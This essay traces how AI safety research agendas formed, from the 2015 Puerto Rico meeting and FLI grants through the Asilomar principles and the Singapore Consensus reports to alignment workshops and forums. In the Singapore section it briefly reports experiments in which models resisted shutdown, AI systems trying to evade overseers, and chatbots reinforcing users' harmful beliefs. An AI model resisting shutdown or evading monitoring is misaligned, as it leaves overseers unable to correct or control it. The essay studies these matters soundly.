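Musk announced his $10 million gift to the institute on 15 January, ten days after the meeting. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He was interested in the subject before the meeting. He had publicly recommended Bostrom's book the previous August and was already an adviser to CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity's survival. But the meeting gave him a list of respected researchers to cite and a document that applicants could work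 from, so it probably sped up the gift and influenced its purpose.

### What the grants paid for

The institute received about 300 applications requesting about $100 million in total, and invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals, according to Future of Life Institute (2015). On 1 July it announced 37 awards. The amounts in its annual report total $6.7 million, including $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, an American funder that contributed because it thought good proposals would otherwise be rejected.

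The table sorts 19 of the 37 grants by their titles. Many of the others were about making AI systems more reliable or easier to understand.

| Topic | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effects | 3 | $345,000 |
| Regulation, weapons and professional ethics | 3 | $379,000 |
| Building ethical rules into machines | 3 | $675,000 |
| Verification | 3 | $338,000 |
| Security | 1 | $99,000 |
| Learning what people value | 3 | $590,000 |
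| Privacy | 0 | – |
| "Containers" for dangerous AI systems | 0 | – |
| A centre for AI strategy and policy | 1 | $1,500,000 |
| Training in rational thinking | 2 | $200,000 |

The grants followed the research priorities fairly well on technical subjects, but the largest grant did not. It gave more than a fifth of the money to a centre for strategy and policy, led by Bostrom and shared between Oxford and Cambridge, although Russell and colleagues had given such work only a few lines. The institute's call for proposals had a separate category for centres, which seems to have mattered more than the list of problems. The two grants for training in rational thinking matched nothing on the list.

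At least 13 of the 37 lead recipients appear in the conference photograph, and their grants account for about half of the money. The overlap could reflect insularity, or it could be a selection effect, since the organisers had invited people who already worked on these problems. Distinguishing between the two would require knowing how many participants applied and failed. Open Philanthropy, which took part in the review, thought the panel had judged proposals on quality without favouring either mainstream academics or people already in AI safety.

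Some of the grants paid for an agenda that already existed. In its proposal, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, MIRI cited the priorities document and promised to "continue our preliminary efforts" on several problems. In that document, Russell and colleagues had cited MIRI's reports on those problems.

About 18 months after the projects began, Open Philanthropy published an assessment that judged four of them particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked promising and would probably not have happened without the programme. Eight grants had gone to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and Open Philanthropy thought these recipients were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. It had also become more concerned that some researchers described their existing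 work as AI safety in order to apply. These judgements came largely from Daniel Dewey, who had co-written the research priorities and helped run the grants programme before joining Open Philanthropy. His doubts are more credible because his involvement gave him reason to judge the programme generously.

The design of the competition also affected the agenda. The institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected that this partly explained why *deep learning*, which trains large neural networks, was under-represented. Deep learning later became the basis of the most capable AI systems, so the programme was weak in an area that soon became central to the field.

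The meeting may also have influenced a government funder. Partly because of the open letter, an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, who argued for including similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. The effect was small, but it reached researchers with no connection to the institute.

### Twenty-three principles at Asilomar

In January 2017 the institute held a two-day workshop for its grant recipients at Asilomar, followed by a two-and-a-half-day conference. It wanted to find out whether people in AI shared a vision for the technology. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, called the effort "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity", in a comment reproduced in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*.

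Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers and participants wrote the principles:

1. The organisers collected opinions from existing reports on AI and reduced them to a list of principles.
2. They surveyed the participants before the meeting and revised the list heavily.
3. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles. They improved some, added several new ones and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one.
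4. The organisers surveyed everyone on every version and kept the principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

Under this endorsement threshold, slightly more than 10% of participants at Asilomar in 2017 could block a text, whereas 10% were enough to publish one at the 2025 biotechnology meeting.

The threshold also applied to each principle separately, so the 90% figure alone does not show that 90% of the participants supported the whole statement. If 100 people voted and all 23 principles only just passed, with ten people against each, there would be 230 objections. That is more than two per person, so every participant could have disagreed with part of the list. The actual margins may have been much wider.

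Such a high threshold favours wording that few participants have reason to reject. If 80% of participants support a precise version of a principle and 95% support a vague one, only the vague version passes.

After an April 2026 meeting at Asilomar on AI in nuclear and biological security, the conference secretariat adopted a set of principles itself rather than asking participants to vote. It drew on the discussions of more than 100 experts. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published the principles as *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*.

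### What the wording gained and lost

The Capability Caution principle is that, because there is no consensus, people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Because it does not predict superhuman AI, it was acceptable to both sides of an argument that the AAAI panel had settled in favour of the sceptics.

The drawback was that signatories could interpret the principle differently. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the literal wording but disliked what he saw as a hint that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He thought this distracted from job losses and from terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the same sentence as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for it. Someone deciding which research to fund would get opposite advice from these two supporters.

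The Value Alignment principle is that designers should be able to assure that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems match human values "throughout their operation". This is demanding because it covers a system's whole working life, including anything it learns after release, and requires some form of assurance as well as good behaviour. But it leaves open whose values count and what assurance would be sufficient. Russell and colleagues had at least proposed methods for finding out what people want. The principle applies only to "highly autonomous" systems, though Francesca Rossi, another signatory, wanted it to cover systems that advise a human who makes the final decision.

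Under the principle on research funding, investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use. Its examples include research on preventing malfunctions and hacking, but it sets no amount, so a company spending billions on AI could comply by employing one safety researcher. Advocates can still quote the principle as an agreed text, and a California resolution reproduced on LegiScan recites all 23 principles.

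### Who was missing

Bill Hibbard, who writes about AI safety and ethics, attended the Puerto Rico meeting but was not invited to Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he objected that the principles require transparency only when AI causes harm or makes judicial decisions. He wanted everyone to know what every advanced system is for and how it works. Without that, he argued, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret ambiguous principles fairly. He refused to sign the principles, and wrote that he or either of two like-minded colleagues could have argued for a stronger one had they attended.

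An openness proposal could probably have reached the ballot, since the small groups did add new principles, but winning 90% approval would have been much harder. Hibbard himself expected many people to object that openness would make them lose a competitive advantage, and a little over a tenth of the participants could have blocked the proposal. His absence mattered less than the combination of the guest list and the 90% rule, which gave company researchers an effective veto if enough of them attended and agreed.

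Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue more broadly that an invitation-only meeting restricted public participation, strengthened the industry's control over AI governance and promoted *longtermism*, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now. They are right that the public had no part in choosing the questions or voting on the answers. Their evidence about the organisers' motives is weaker. For example, they say that much of the programme was about matters such as ways to circumvent regulation, but the session description they quote is about how to update legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI. Several principles also address present concerns, including privacy and autonomous weapons.

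The organisers defend invitation-only conferences in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles*, arguing that meetings of experts can "significantly improve common understanding". They also published Weld's doubts alongside the principles to start a discussion. In November 2017 they invited Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe, two academics who had criticised the meeting in the *Guardian*, onto the institute's podcast. The episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), lists the public's say in the future among its topics. These are reasonable replies to a charge of secrecy, but they do not really answer Blue and Hogan, who object to experts setting the terms of a debate that other people join afterwards.

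### Other reasons the field grew

The meetings were not the only cause of AI safety's rapid growth after 2015. Bostrom's book had come out six months before Puerto Rico and had already reached Musk. Progress in deep learning made the subject seem less remote, and Selman's slides suggest that it had changed researchers' minds before they arrived. The AAAI panel had also recommended research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, but little happened. The Puerto Rico meeting had a different guest list and a rich donor, but it also took place after six more years of progress, so comparing the two can't show how much the format contributed.

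Researchers also wrote agendas outside these meetings. In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described five problems in terms that machine learning researchers could test, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when nobody has told it to avoid doing so. The paper probably did more than the Puerto Rico priorities to interest deep learning researchers, because it started from the systems they were already building.

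Yet the paper had some ties to the Puerto Rico network. Two of its authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had attended the meeting and received grants from the programme. A third, Dario Amodei, had served on the panel that reviewed the proposals. They might well have written the paper anyway, since all three were already interested in the subject.

The best-supported effect of the Puerto Rico meeting is therefore fairly narrow. It helped direct several million dollars to academic research on AI safety when there was very little money for it, and those funds paid for perhaps a dozen useful projects that would otherwise have started later or not at all.

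### The principle on avoiding a race

The fifth Asilomar principle is that teams developing AI should actively cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Several people from the Puerto Rico network later led or founded rival companies. Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind both spoke at the Puerto Rico meeting. Musk and another participant, Ilya Sutskever, helped found OpenAI in December 2015, and Musk later started xAI. Amodei left OpenAI and became chief executive of Anthropic.

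The principle did not prevent a race between them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited the Asilomar principles in an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but the companies did not pause.

By late 2026 their leaders were themselves asking for limits. Amodei called for a slowdown that September, and Hassabis, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). But they were still competing. In November Musk predicted that xAI's next model would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to the International Business Times UK. Competing was consistent with asking for limits, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival.

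In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Blue and Hogan had made a similar complaint about the Asilomar principles. Amodei's proposal is at least specific enough to enforce, because an inspector could check whether a company had waited 60 days. The 2017 principle refers to safety standards without naming any.

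## The Singapore Consensus of 2025 and 2026

Ten years after the Puerto Rico meeting, Singapore's government gathered AI researchers to agree on a list of problems. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, held a meeting on AI safety research on 26 April 2025 and a second on 18 and 19 May 2026. Each meeting led to a report called the Singapore Consensus. In both years the participants received a draft to comment on, so they revised an agenda that a smaller group had already written.

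### Thirteen agendas and one draft

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe how the first list came about:

1. A planning committee of eight started from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks. Yoshua Bengio, a committee member, had chaired that review, and 33 governments backed it.
2. The committee added proposals from 13 other documents. These included research plans from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several academic surveys, US government guidelines on misuse, and a list of topics that the UK's AI Security Institute wanted to fund.
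3. It sent the resulting draft to everyone who was coming.
4. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text several times.
5. The report came out on 8 May, 12 days after the meeting.

The meeting was part of the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) series. SCAI had announced 50 participants, but more than 100 came, from 11 countries. The programme from SCAI (2025), last updated two days before the meeting, already had one session for each of the report's three areas. The sessions on development and risk assessment lasted 90 minutes each, the one on control lasted an hour, and small groups met for another hour. If 100 people had shared the four hours of full sessions equally, each would have spoken for less than two and a half minutes. Most of the detailed changes probably came from the written comments.

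The three areas follow the life of an AI system:

- *Risk assessment* means measuring how likely and how severe a harm is. One method is the "uplift study", which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without an AI system.
- *Development* means building a system that does what people intend. It covers deciding what the system should do, designing it, and verifying that the result matches the decision.
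- *Control* means monitoring a system once it is running and intervening when necessary, including when the system tries to evade its overseers.

Song and colleagues call this "defence in depth", because a later layer may catch what an earlier one misses. Much of the vocabulary dates back to the Puerto Rico meeting. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, two of the three people who wrote the research priorities that came out of that meeting, sat on the Singapore committee. Three of the four headings in those priorities were verification, validity and control.

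### What changed in 2026

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the list in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They describe much the same process, in which the draft went to a steering committee and all participants, and the writers revised it over several rounds.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | One day | Two days |
| Participants | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries |
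| Committee | 8 members | 14, including the original 8 |
| Time to publication | 12 days | About two months |
| Research areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three and societal resilience |
| Additions | | A note for policymakers and a companion report on AI agents |

*Societal resilience* means preparing institutions and infrastructure for the failures and misuse that prevention does not stop. In 2025 it took up one paragraph at the end of the area on control. Research on tracing AI-generated content and tracking how people use AI moved from control to the new area. Some of its other topics are new, such as how outsiders could monitor AI systems that companies use only internally, and reputation and contracting systems for AI agents that deal with one another.

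The companion report concerns those agents, which plan and act with little supervision. It sets out ten principles in three groups:

- **Design and development:** give an agent only the access it needs (least privilege), make it possible to tell which agent acted (traceable identity), and keep records that others can check (auditability).
- **Testing and deployment:** test agents before release (validated deployment), protect them against attacks such as hidden instructions (adversarial resilience), and stop errors from spreading between them (multi-agent stability).
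- **Operation and monitoring:** check agents while they run (runtime assurance), be able to stop them (interruptibility), make their actions understandable (legibility), and keep people in charge (human oversight).

These principles are about what companies should do now, whereas the main report is about what researchers should study. Bengio and colleagues call the companion report exploratory because both the technical practices and the rules for agents are still immature.

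### Events or discussion?

The two largest changes seem to have come from events outside the meeting. According to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026), the organisers called the second meeting to update the list for a year in which misuse had grown and companies were expected to deploy many more agents. Bengio and colleagues made resilience a separate area because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Their examples include largely automated cyberattacks using Anthropic's Claude, a steep rise in sexual deepfakes, and suicides in which chatbots had supported people's harmful beliefs. The organisers had thus settled the main themes before the meeting, although participants may have influenced how the writers handled them.

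Neither report includes the draft or the comments, so readers can't trace any particular change to the discussion. They can only look for changes that the year's events don't explain, and there are at least three.

In 2025 the control area included an entry on corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) and agent foundations, the theory of how idealised agents reason. The 2026 main report has no such entry, even though Bengio and colleagues cite new experiments in which models resisted being shut down. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did much of the early work on both subjects, contributed in 2025 but not in 2026. This may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the guest list affects the agenda.

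Research on AI systems that are safe by design, with mathematical guarantees, had its own subsection in the 2025 Singapore Consensus. The subsection drew on a paper that Bengio, Russell and Tegmark had helped write. The 2026 version covered this research in only part of one paragraph, with a note that current methods are not practical for the most advanced systems. All three were still on the committee, so its members were evidently not just protecting their own projects.

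The third change concerns *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another. The 2025 report had a paragraph on preventing people from copying a company's model this way, but the 2026 main report does not. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, companies that had no contributors in 2025. Competitors have opposing interests in distillation, which could make the subject hard to keep in a shared text. The writers may instead have cut it just to make room.

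### Who wrote the sources

Most of the committee had helped write some of its source material. Besides Bengio's role in the International AI Safety Report, six of the eight members had co-written *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* that was one of the 13 other documents. Two of the five people who coordinated the writing, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, had also co-written the International AI Safety Report. Song and colleagues cite a paper from Tegmark's research group as an example of promising work on loss of control. In 2026 Casper was a lead writer, and the subsection on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, cites his work from 2025 six times.

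Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, where the people who know a subject best have usually written about it. Casper, for instance, specializes in open-weight models. Several of the other sources came from companies and government bodies that no committee member belonged to, so the draft was broader than the committee's own writing.

The draft may have mattered more than the overlap. A topic already in the draft stays unless somebody objects, but somebody has to propose a missing topic, write it up and persuade the writers to include it. A committee that drafts beforehand therefore has a large influence even if it accepts every reasonable comment. Starting without a draft has drawbacks too. The Dartmouth workshop had no common draft and produced no report, and 100 people could hardly have written a detailed survey of a field in one day.

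The steering committee also changed much less than the other participants did, so any new ideas that newcomers brought went to largely the same committee. Twelve of its 14 members in 2026 had been involved in 2025, compared with only about a quarter of the other 106 or so people named in the 2026 report.

### Leaving policy out

Both reports limit their scope to technical research on general-purpose AI and exclude research on AI policy. This limit makes agreement easier, as a similar one did at Asilomar in 1975. Researchers from China, the United States and Europe can agree that the world needs better tests for dangerous capabilities without agreeing on who should regulate AI companies.

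The disadvantage is clear from the conclusion of the 2026 report, where Bengio and colleagues write that a lack of science may not be the main obstacle to managing the risks. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to prevent them, but market incentives were too weak to make companies act. If they are right, research on which laws or penalties would change companies' behaviour might do more good than another method of testing models, but the scope rule excludes it.

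The rule has loosened in practice. The 2026 priorities include studying why organisations fail to apply known safeguards, which measures governments and companies could use against wider social harms, and how markets might adapt to AI agents. Many people would call this policy research. The growth of societal resilience as a topic made the boundary hard to keep, because a society's ability to recover from a cyberattack depends on its institutions as well as its software.

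### Priorities without a ranking

Neither report mentions a vote or an endorsement threshold, whereas the organisers at Asilomar required 90% support for each principle in 2017 and 10% for each text in 2025. The Singapore contributors took part as individuals, and their employers did not endorse the result. The list of names therefore shows who took part, but not which proposals each person supported.

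The organisers' wish to demonstrate agreement may explain why there is no count of objections. SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the web page that introduces the first report, describes it as a document that "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus".

Song and colleagues note that expert opinion on whether humans will lose control of AI within several years ranges from implausible to likely. This disagreement is about the risk, and readers learn almost nothing about which research the participants disagreed on. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement on priorities but concede that "not all contributors agree on how to best *prioritize*" the research objectives. They do not describe the competing views.

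This is a serious weakness in a list of priorities, because choosing what to fund first is harder than agreeing that a topic is worth studying. A funder who could afford three projects could use either report to justify almost any three.

The 2026 report partly ranks research topics. The note for policymakers by Bengio and colleagues lists the most urgent research for each of seven subjects, such as cyberattacks, child safety and loss of control. But the note still refers to 16 of the main report's 21 numbered topics. The five it leaves out include *interpretability*, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and methods for calculating the probability of dangerous behaviour. Leaving these topics out may amount to ranking them low, though Bengio and colleagues do not describe it that way.

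The organisers could easily have measured priorities by asking each participant to divide 100 points among the 21 topics. They would have needed to publish the spread as well as the averages. Interpretability would average 10 points if everyone gave it 10, but also if half the participants gave it 20 and half gave it none, so the average alone could not distinguish mild agreement from a field divided over the value of the work.

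### A text that rivals can share

The strongest argument for the Singapore format is its range of participants. In February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Davies reports in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* that Tegmark thought this had left a false impression that people disagree about AI safety. Two months later, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta contributed to the same text as researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, a committee member, called it a promising sign "in an era of geopolitical fragmentation".

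Both reports also identify "areas of mutual interest", research that competitors could share with little disadvantage. The precedent is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but share safety information. For AI, the examples include records of serious incidents, agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk and, in 2026, filters that remove instructions for biological weapons from training data. No developer gains an advantage by keeping such instructions in its data, so a company loses little by sharing its filter. Identifying these areas is probably more useful than the general list, because it shows rivals where to begin.

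A shared vocabulary helps as well. Researchers use "alignment", for example, in several incompatible ways, and each report has a glossary that defines such terms for its own purposes without claiming that its definitions are the best. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from IMDA argue that this common language will help countries in Southeast Asia coordinate their research and regulation.

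The officials were praising their own agency's project, and Singapore has an interest in its success. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) told the second meeting that the country cannot outspend larger rivals and wants to attract AI companies by being a trusted place to work. She called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". IMDA staff helped coordinate the writing in both years, and both reports open with the argument that safety research lets people "embrace AI with confidence". A host with that strategy would naturally prefer a text that presents safety as good for business, though this does not make the research list wrong.

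### Short statements with signatures

The International Dialogues on AI Safety involve some of the same people but use a very different format. Since 2023, small groups of mostly senior scientists from China and Western countries have met for a few days at a time. Each meeting ends with a short statement that participants sign by name. Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, all members of the 2026 steering committee in Singapore, signed the first statement at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023.

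The statements are much more specific about what others should do. At Ditchley the signatories called on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Singapore, by contrast, Song and colleagues asked for "accelerated investment in research" without giving an amount.

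A signature also shows more clearly what a person supports. But the dialogues do not show how much opposition there is either, since the organisers choose whom to invite and those who disagree can decline to sign. The dialogues' small size and academic membership also make it easier to agree on strong wording. An employee of an AI company could hardly sign a demand about the company's budget without permission, but could comment on a list of research topics in a personal capacity.

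A one-page statement can show a government that respected scientists on both sides of a rivalry want a particular limit, but it can't show a laboratory what to work on next. A survey like the Singapore Consensus at least describes the options, although neither format has produced a ranking of research problems.

### Has anyone used the list?

There is little public evidence that the Singapore Consensus has changed what anyone funds. Teo said in May 2026 that she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for the projects it prioritises, but named no funder, amount or project. In the clearest connection with a funding programme, the programme influenced the Consensus, since the UK institute's list of grant topics was one of the sources for the 2025 draft. By comparison, participants left the Puerto Rico meeting with a similar document, and within six months the Future of Life Institute had awarded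 37 grants.

The first report did lead to more discussion. Two AI safety organisations, Concordia AI and the Safe AI Forum, organised a workshop in Singapore with the Singapore AI Safety Hub to consider what was working and what was missing. The three groups' *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities* shows 38 people planning to attend. Staff from all three contributed to the 2026 report, and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, joined the steering committee. This follow-up shows more influence on the next version of the list than on research.

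It may be too early to expect more, since the second report appeared only in July 2026 and research programmes often take a year or more to set up. Stronger evidence would be a call for proposals that cites the Consensus, or a funder that added topics after reading it. A project that falls under one of its headings isn't evidence of its influence, because the headings cover most of the field.

The closest thing to a practical result is a proposal on incident reporting, which both reports list as an area of mutual interest. On 28 October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for sharing lessons from serious AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He was speaking at an online meeting of leaders that Norway and Finland hosted. His government had paid for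 two meetings that recommended such a system, and they may well have influenced him, but he could also have taken the idea from aviation, which has shared accident data for decades.

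## Alignment researchers' own workshops, forums and networks

Researchers at the Singapore meetings were asked to comment on an agenda once a year. The rest of the time, alignment researchers mostly find problems and collaborators through workshops, conferences and online forums that they set up themselves. At first they had few alternatives. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) reported that the field still had no independent conference and relied partly on workshops and panels at large machine learning conferences.

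| | Size | Who gets in | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research workshops, 2013–2018 | Usually 8 to 13, at most 20 | People MIRI invites, some after applying | Technical reports, forum posts |
| Alignment Workshops, since 2023 | 80 to more than 200 | People the organisers invite, some after filling in a form | Talks, many of them recorded |
| ILIAD, since 2024 | 100 to 200 | Anyone can apply | Sessions that participants run, some papers |
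| LessWrong | No limit | Anyone can sign up | Posts and comments |
| Alignment Forum | 50 to 100 members in 2021 | People whom existing members trust | Posts and comments |

### MIRI's workshops and the problem of logical uncertainty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted mathematicians to work on the theory behind safe AI. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 25 meetings between April 2013 and July 2018, nearly all in Berkeley, California. Most lasted between a weekend and a week, though the first on the list ran for three weeks.

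The same people often came back to MIRI's workshops. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, attended 15 of the 21 with a published list of participants. MIRI (2014) announced that all nine participants in the May 2014 workshop had been to an earlier one, but also invited people with a strong background in mathematics to apply for later workshops. MIRI paid for local workshops called MIRIx, partly to find people to hire and to invite to the main workshops. The Future of Humanity Institute hosted one in Oxford whose stated purpose was to develop the technical agenda for AI safety. Its participants included Nick Bostrom and Paul Christiano.

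One problem researchers worked on at MIRI's workshops was *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about things that follow from what a reasoner already believes but that it hasn't worked out. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Someone who has not calculated the millionth digit of pi might sensibly give each of the ten digits a 10% chance, but the theory allows only 0% or 100%, because the rules of arithmetic already settle the answer. Computers also have limited time to calculate, so MIRI wanted a theory of how they should reason about answers they have not yet worked out.

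In July 2013 eight people spent a week on this and related problems, building on earlier work by one of them, Abram Demski. They considered a reasoner that learns mathematics roughly as scientists learn laws of nature, growing more confident in a general statement as more cases support it. This suits a statement such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", which a single counterexample would refute. It is less suited to "there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two", which means there is always a larger such pair, so no finite list of cases can confirm or refute it. The participants proved that a method that becomes certain of every true statement of the first kind can end up giving zero probability to true statements of the second kind.

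Participants returned to the subject in Oxford that November and in Berkeley in December. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* reports that results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear, so the December group wrote seven short papers during the meeting and in the days after it. In 2015 MIRI held two introductory workshops on logical uncertainty, with 11 people at each. Scott Garrabrant attended a related workshop that year, and in 2016 he and four colleagues published a method called logical induction.

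By then logical uncertainty was part of agent foundations, the subject that dropped out of the Singapore Consensus in 2026. Research on agent foundations continued after the workshops ended and is still a topic at the ILIAD conferences, where several people from MIRI's workshops have also taken part. Demski had started working on logical uncertainty before the July 2013 meeting, so the work did not originate at the workshops. They probably sped it up by giving a few mathematicians a week at a time to think about the problem together, and by bringing in newcomers who might otherwise have come across it only online.

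The theory has had less influence on people who train AI systems. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that many theoretical proposals remain disconnected from how companies build modern models. MIRI began holding workshops on machine learning in 2016. Its list of research workshops ends in July 2018, and MIRI discontinued MIRIx as of 2024.

### Inviting machine learning researchers

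The first Alignment Workshop was held in San Francisco in February 2023. Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University organised it for 80 leading machine learning researchers, according to *Alignment Workshop Talks*. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI opened it with a talk on confronting the possibility of artificial general intelligence. The organisers later published recordings that included the audience's questions and objections.

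FAR.AI hosted the next alignment workshop in New Orleans in December 2023, with 149 participants (Tan, 2024, *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*). It took place just before NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, so many of the people FAR.AI wanted to attend were probably travelling there anyway. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, records that Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $166,500 for the workshop, or about $1,100 per participant.

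By 2026, workshops in the series had also been held in Vienna, Singapore, San Diego, London and Seoul. The *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* had a programme committee from universities in South Korea and China. Journalists could walk around freely but could not report a conversation unless the other person agreed. FAR.AI has also begun holding meetings for policymakers, and *Alignment Workshop* announces one in Brussels for February 2027.

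The *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form* tells people not to expect a reply. It asks whether they already do AI safety research, and FAR.AI strongly prefers that they include a link to their publications, which must put people who haven't published at a disadvantage.

Lim, the newcomer who attended in London, found that people were more willing to talk because everyone there had passed the same selection. Lim used an app that listed the participants to arrange three or four individual meetings a day. Lim was studying how to tell whether dangerous knowledge is really gone from a model or just no longer appears in its output. Two people separately recommended the same researcher, who then criticised the project as if he were reviewing a paper. Lim also met a possible collaborator by chance over coffee. This account fits the Scialog evidence that contact helps people form teams, but it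 comes from only one person, who had been admitted.

### ILIAD and its proceedings

ILIAD, a five-day conference in Berkeley on the mathematical side of alignment, gives participants more control over the programme. Since 2025 it has been an "unconference", at which participants propose and lead the sessions. The first ILIAD, in 2024, combined such sessions with tracks on set topics. *Announcing ILIAD* listed Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, another veteran of MIRI's workshops, as speakers. For August 2026, *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* advertised 150 to 200 places, free tickets and, for those who needed it, help with travel.

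The organisers still limit the agenda by choosing the subject and the participants. Within those limits, someone with an unfashionable idea needs only an empty room and a few interested people to hold a session, while a speaker at an Alignment Workshop needs the organisers' approval.

ILIAD also published nine papers from its 2024 conference as the first issue of the *Proceedings of ILIAD*, which its editors intended to connect the Alignment Forum with academia. The editors pay reviewers and have them write an abstract for each accepted paper. *An Alignment Journal* describes a planned journal whose founders want to do the same. They argue that a bare decision to accept or reject throws away what the reviewer learned about a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

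### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Much of the field's discussion happens in writing, on the website LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. LessWrong grew out of *rationalism*, a movement of people who try to reason better and who were early to worry about AI. To join the Alignment Forum, a person must earn "significant trust" from its members, and the moderators suggest first posting a lot of good work on LessWrong.

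Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the discussions on both sites as faster and more detailed than those in traditional venues. But LessWrong also carries posts on subjects such as transhumanism, and some of its old assumptions about how AI systems would reason put off established academics. David Krueger of the University of Montreal wrote there that some academics place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little but feel very confident.

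*From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of AI risk discussions on LessWrong around the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, found that the discussions moved towards more tangible dangers without splitting into rival camps. Outside events seem to have caused much of this change, as with the Singapore Consensus.

### How the community recruits and teaches

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, and four colleagues began to study how this community had formed. They published the results as *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They started with the FTX Future Fund, through which Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and supporter of effective altruism, was paying for AI safety work. The fund dissolved when his company went bankrupt in 2022.

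*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes itself as an ethnography, meaning its authors observed how members of the community behave. According to Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, they looked at four activities: running web forums and giving career advice, forecasting AI progress, writing research papers, and holding prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one *epistemic community*, with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

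On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described how people join the community. Many had studied computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy. They read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and followed the same blogs. Members posted research on the forums without formal review, and others quickly built on it. Some people stayed mainly for the company. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she still met people who disagreed with some of effective altruism's ideas but liked the community.

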